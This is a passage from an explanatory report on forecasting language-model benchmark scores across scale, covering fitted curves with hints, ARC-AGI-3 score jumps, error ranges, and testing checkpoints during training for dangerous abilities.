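On GSM8K, they fitted the curve to small models from the Delphi family and forecast the score of a model with at least 1,000 times as much compute. The model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same small models' ordinary scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. Over all the families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without. Standard curves could also be far too high. One fitted to two small Qwen2.5 models predicted nearly 100% for a larger model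 that scored 12%.

These are the best published results for models that start near zero, but the standard curve was easy to beat because it had almost nothing to fit. The hints require worked solutions, which may not exist for the abilities that most worry developers. The main comparison also leaves out cases in which every model scored zero on the original test, so it provides little evidence of how often the method would predict a jump that never comes. Chance differences between runs also affect accuracy. The Delphi forecasts that relied on a stronger model missed by an average of 3.3 points with several random seeds per size and 10.2 points with only the original seed.

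### A steady index and a sudden jump

Current models' scores on a single benchmark and on a combined index provide an uncontrolled check on these findings. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to a revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation reported 30.16% on 24 July in *Claude Opus 5*, and 62.7% on 3 September in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, rose steadily. Epoch put the rate at about 15 points a year in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and at 14 points a year since September 2024 in an analysis published in September 2026.

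A steady average is compatible with sudden jumps if different tests jump at different times. In this invented example, a test's score depends on how far a model's general ability is above or below the test's difficulty:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)/2))

| Ability | Test of difficulty 140 | Test of difficulty 150 | Test of difficulty 160 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
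| 145 | 92% | 8% | 0% | 33% |
| 155 | 100% | 92% | 8% | 67% |
| 165 | 100% | 100% | 92% | 97% |

Each test jumps by about 85 points in a single step, while the average rises by 31 to 33 points at every step. Someone who knew only the average could predict its next value well, but not when the hardest test would jump, because a score of zero gives almost no information about how difficult a test is. A model with an ability of 145 would score 0% on a test of difficulty 160 and also on one of difficulty 200.

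The ARC-AGI-3 scores look much less abrupt on a log-odds scale, which converts a score s to log(s/(1 − s)) and turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. A line through the March and July values would have predicted between 60% and 68% for 3 September, depending on which day in March is used for the first value. This only partly supports the view that a better scale can repair a forecast, because the calculation uses hindsight and just three points. It also needs the July score, since the March score alone gives no slope, and most of the jump on this scale had already happened by July.

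None of this shows the effect of model size, because the March and September scores come from different companies' models, whose training data and methods differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites findings that training after the main run can make models with similar compute perform very differently. The software around the model also matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long contexts. Even a forecaster who knew everything about the model could have been wrong by 37 points if they hadn't specified the set-up.

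The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, compared forecasts with recent test results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This is a reason to widen the upper range of forecasts for the best models' scores. It is not a reason to raise every forecast, because statistical forecasts have been both too high and too low, as the GSM8K and Qwen2.5 examples show.

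### Ranges and testing during training

A forecaster can reasonably extrapolate the loss, the probability of correct answers averaged over a whole test, and accuracy on tests where several small models score clearly above chance. The published average errors are too narrow to use as ranges, because forecasts often miss by more than the average. If errors follow a normal distribution, 90% of them fall within about twice the mean error, or 2.4 times the median error. The last column of this table applies that rule.

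| Situation | Compute of the target | Published error | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models above chance (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 7 times the largest fitted run | 2.0 points (mean) | ±4 points |
| Loss converted to accuracy (Bhagia and colleagues) | 80 to 200 times | 4.0 points (mean) | ±8 points |
| Small models near zero, with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Varies, up to more than 1,000 times | 4.3 points (median) | ±10 points |

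These ranges are minimums, because they come from tests the researchers selected, in models trained by a consistent recipe, and depend on the trend continuing. Krajewski and colleagues say they did not produce calibrated intervals. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier methods had not been tested on graduate-level science or olympiad programming. The hinted forecasts have since covered competition mathematics and a set of very hard expert questions, but mostly in model families with only five or six sizes.

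When small models are at chance and there are no worked solutions to use as hints, a single range is misleading because the result may well be either close to chance or far above it. A forecaster might instead give a 70% chance that the score will stay below 5% and a 30% chance that it will fall between 20% and 80%. A central estimate of about 15% would describe neither outcome. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, identical training runs split into successes and failures, which suggests that some of this uncertainty would remain even with a perfect forecast of the average.

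If a jump in such an ability would be dangerous, the developer should test for it during training. The shortest successful warning in the fine-tuning results covered a 1.9-fold increase in compute, so as a rough guide, tests should come somewhat more often than every doubling. Each test should include a version of the checkpoint fine-tuned on the task, since an ordinary prompt may show nothing until the ability has arrived. Testing this way lets the developer stop training before using more compute.

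Signals measured during a training run might eventually give earlier warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports forecasts of when an ability would appear in small, controlled models. The forecasts gave ranges 300 training steps wide, which contained the true step in all 15 held-out runs. In two further tests with rules fixed in advance, the forecasts succeeded in 10 of 10 runs and 9 of 10 runs. But in an artificial language designed to mislead the method, its basic signal gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop. Only a stricter combination of signals avoided this. The work is a single-author preprint on very small models, so it does not replace testing the large model directly.
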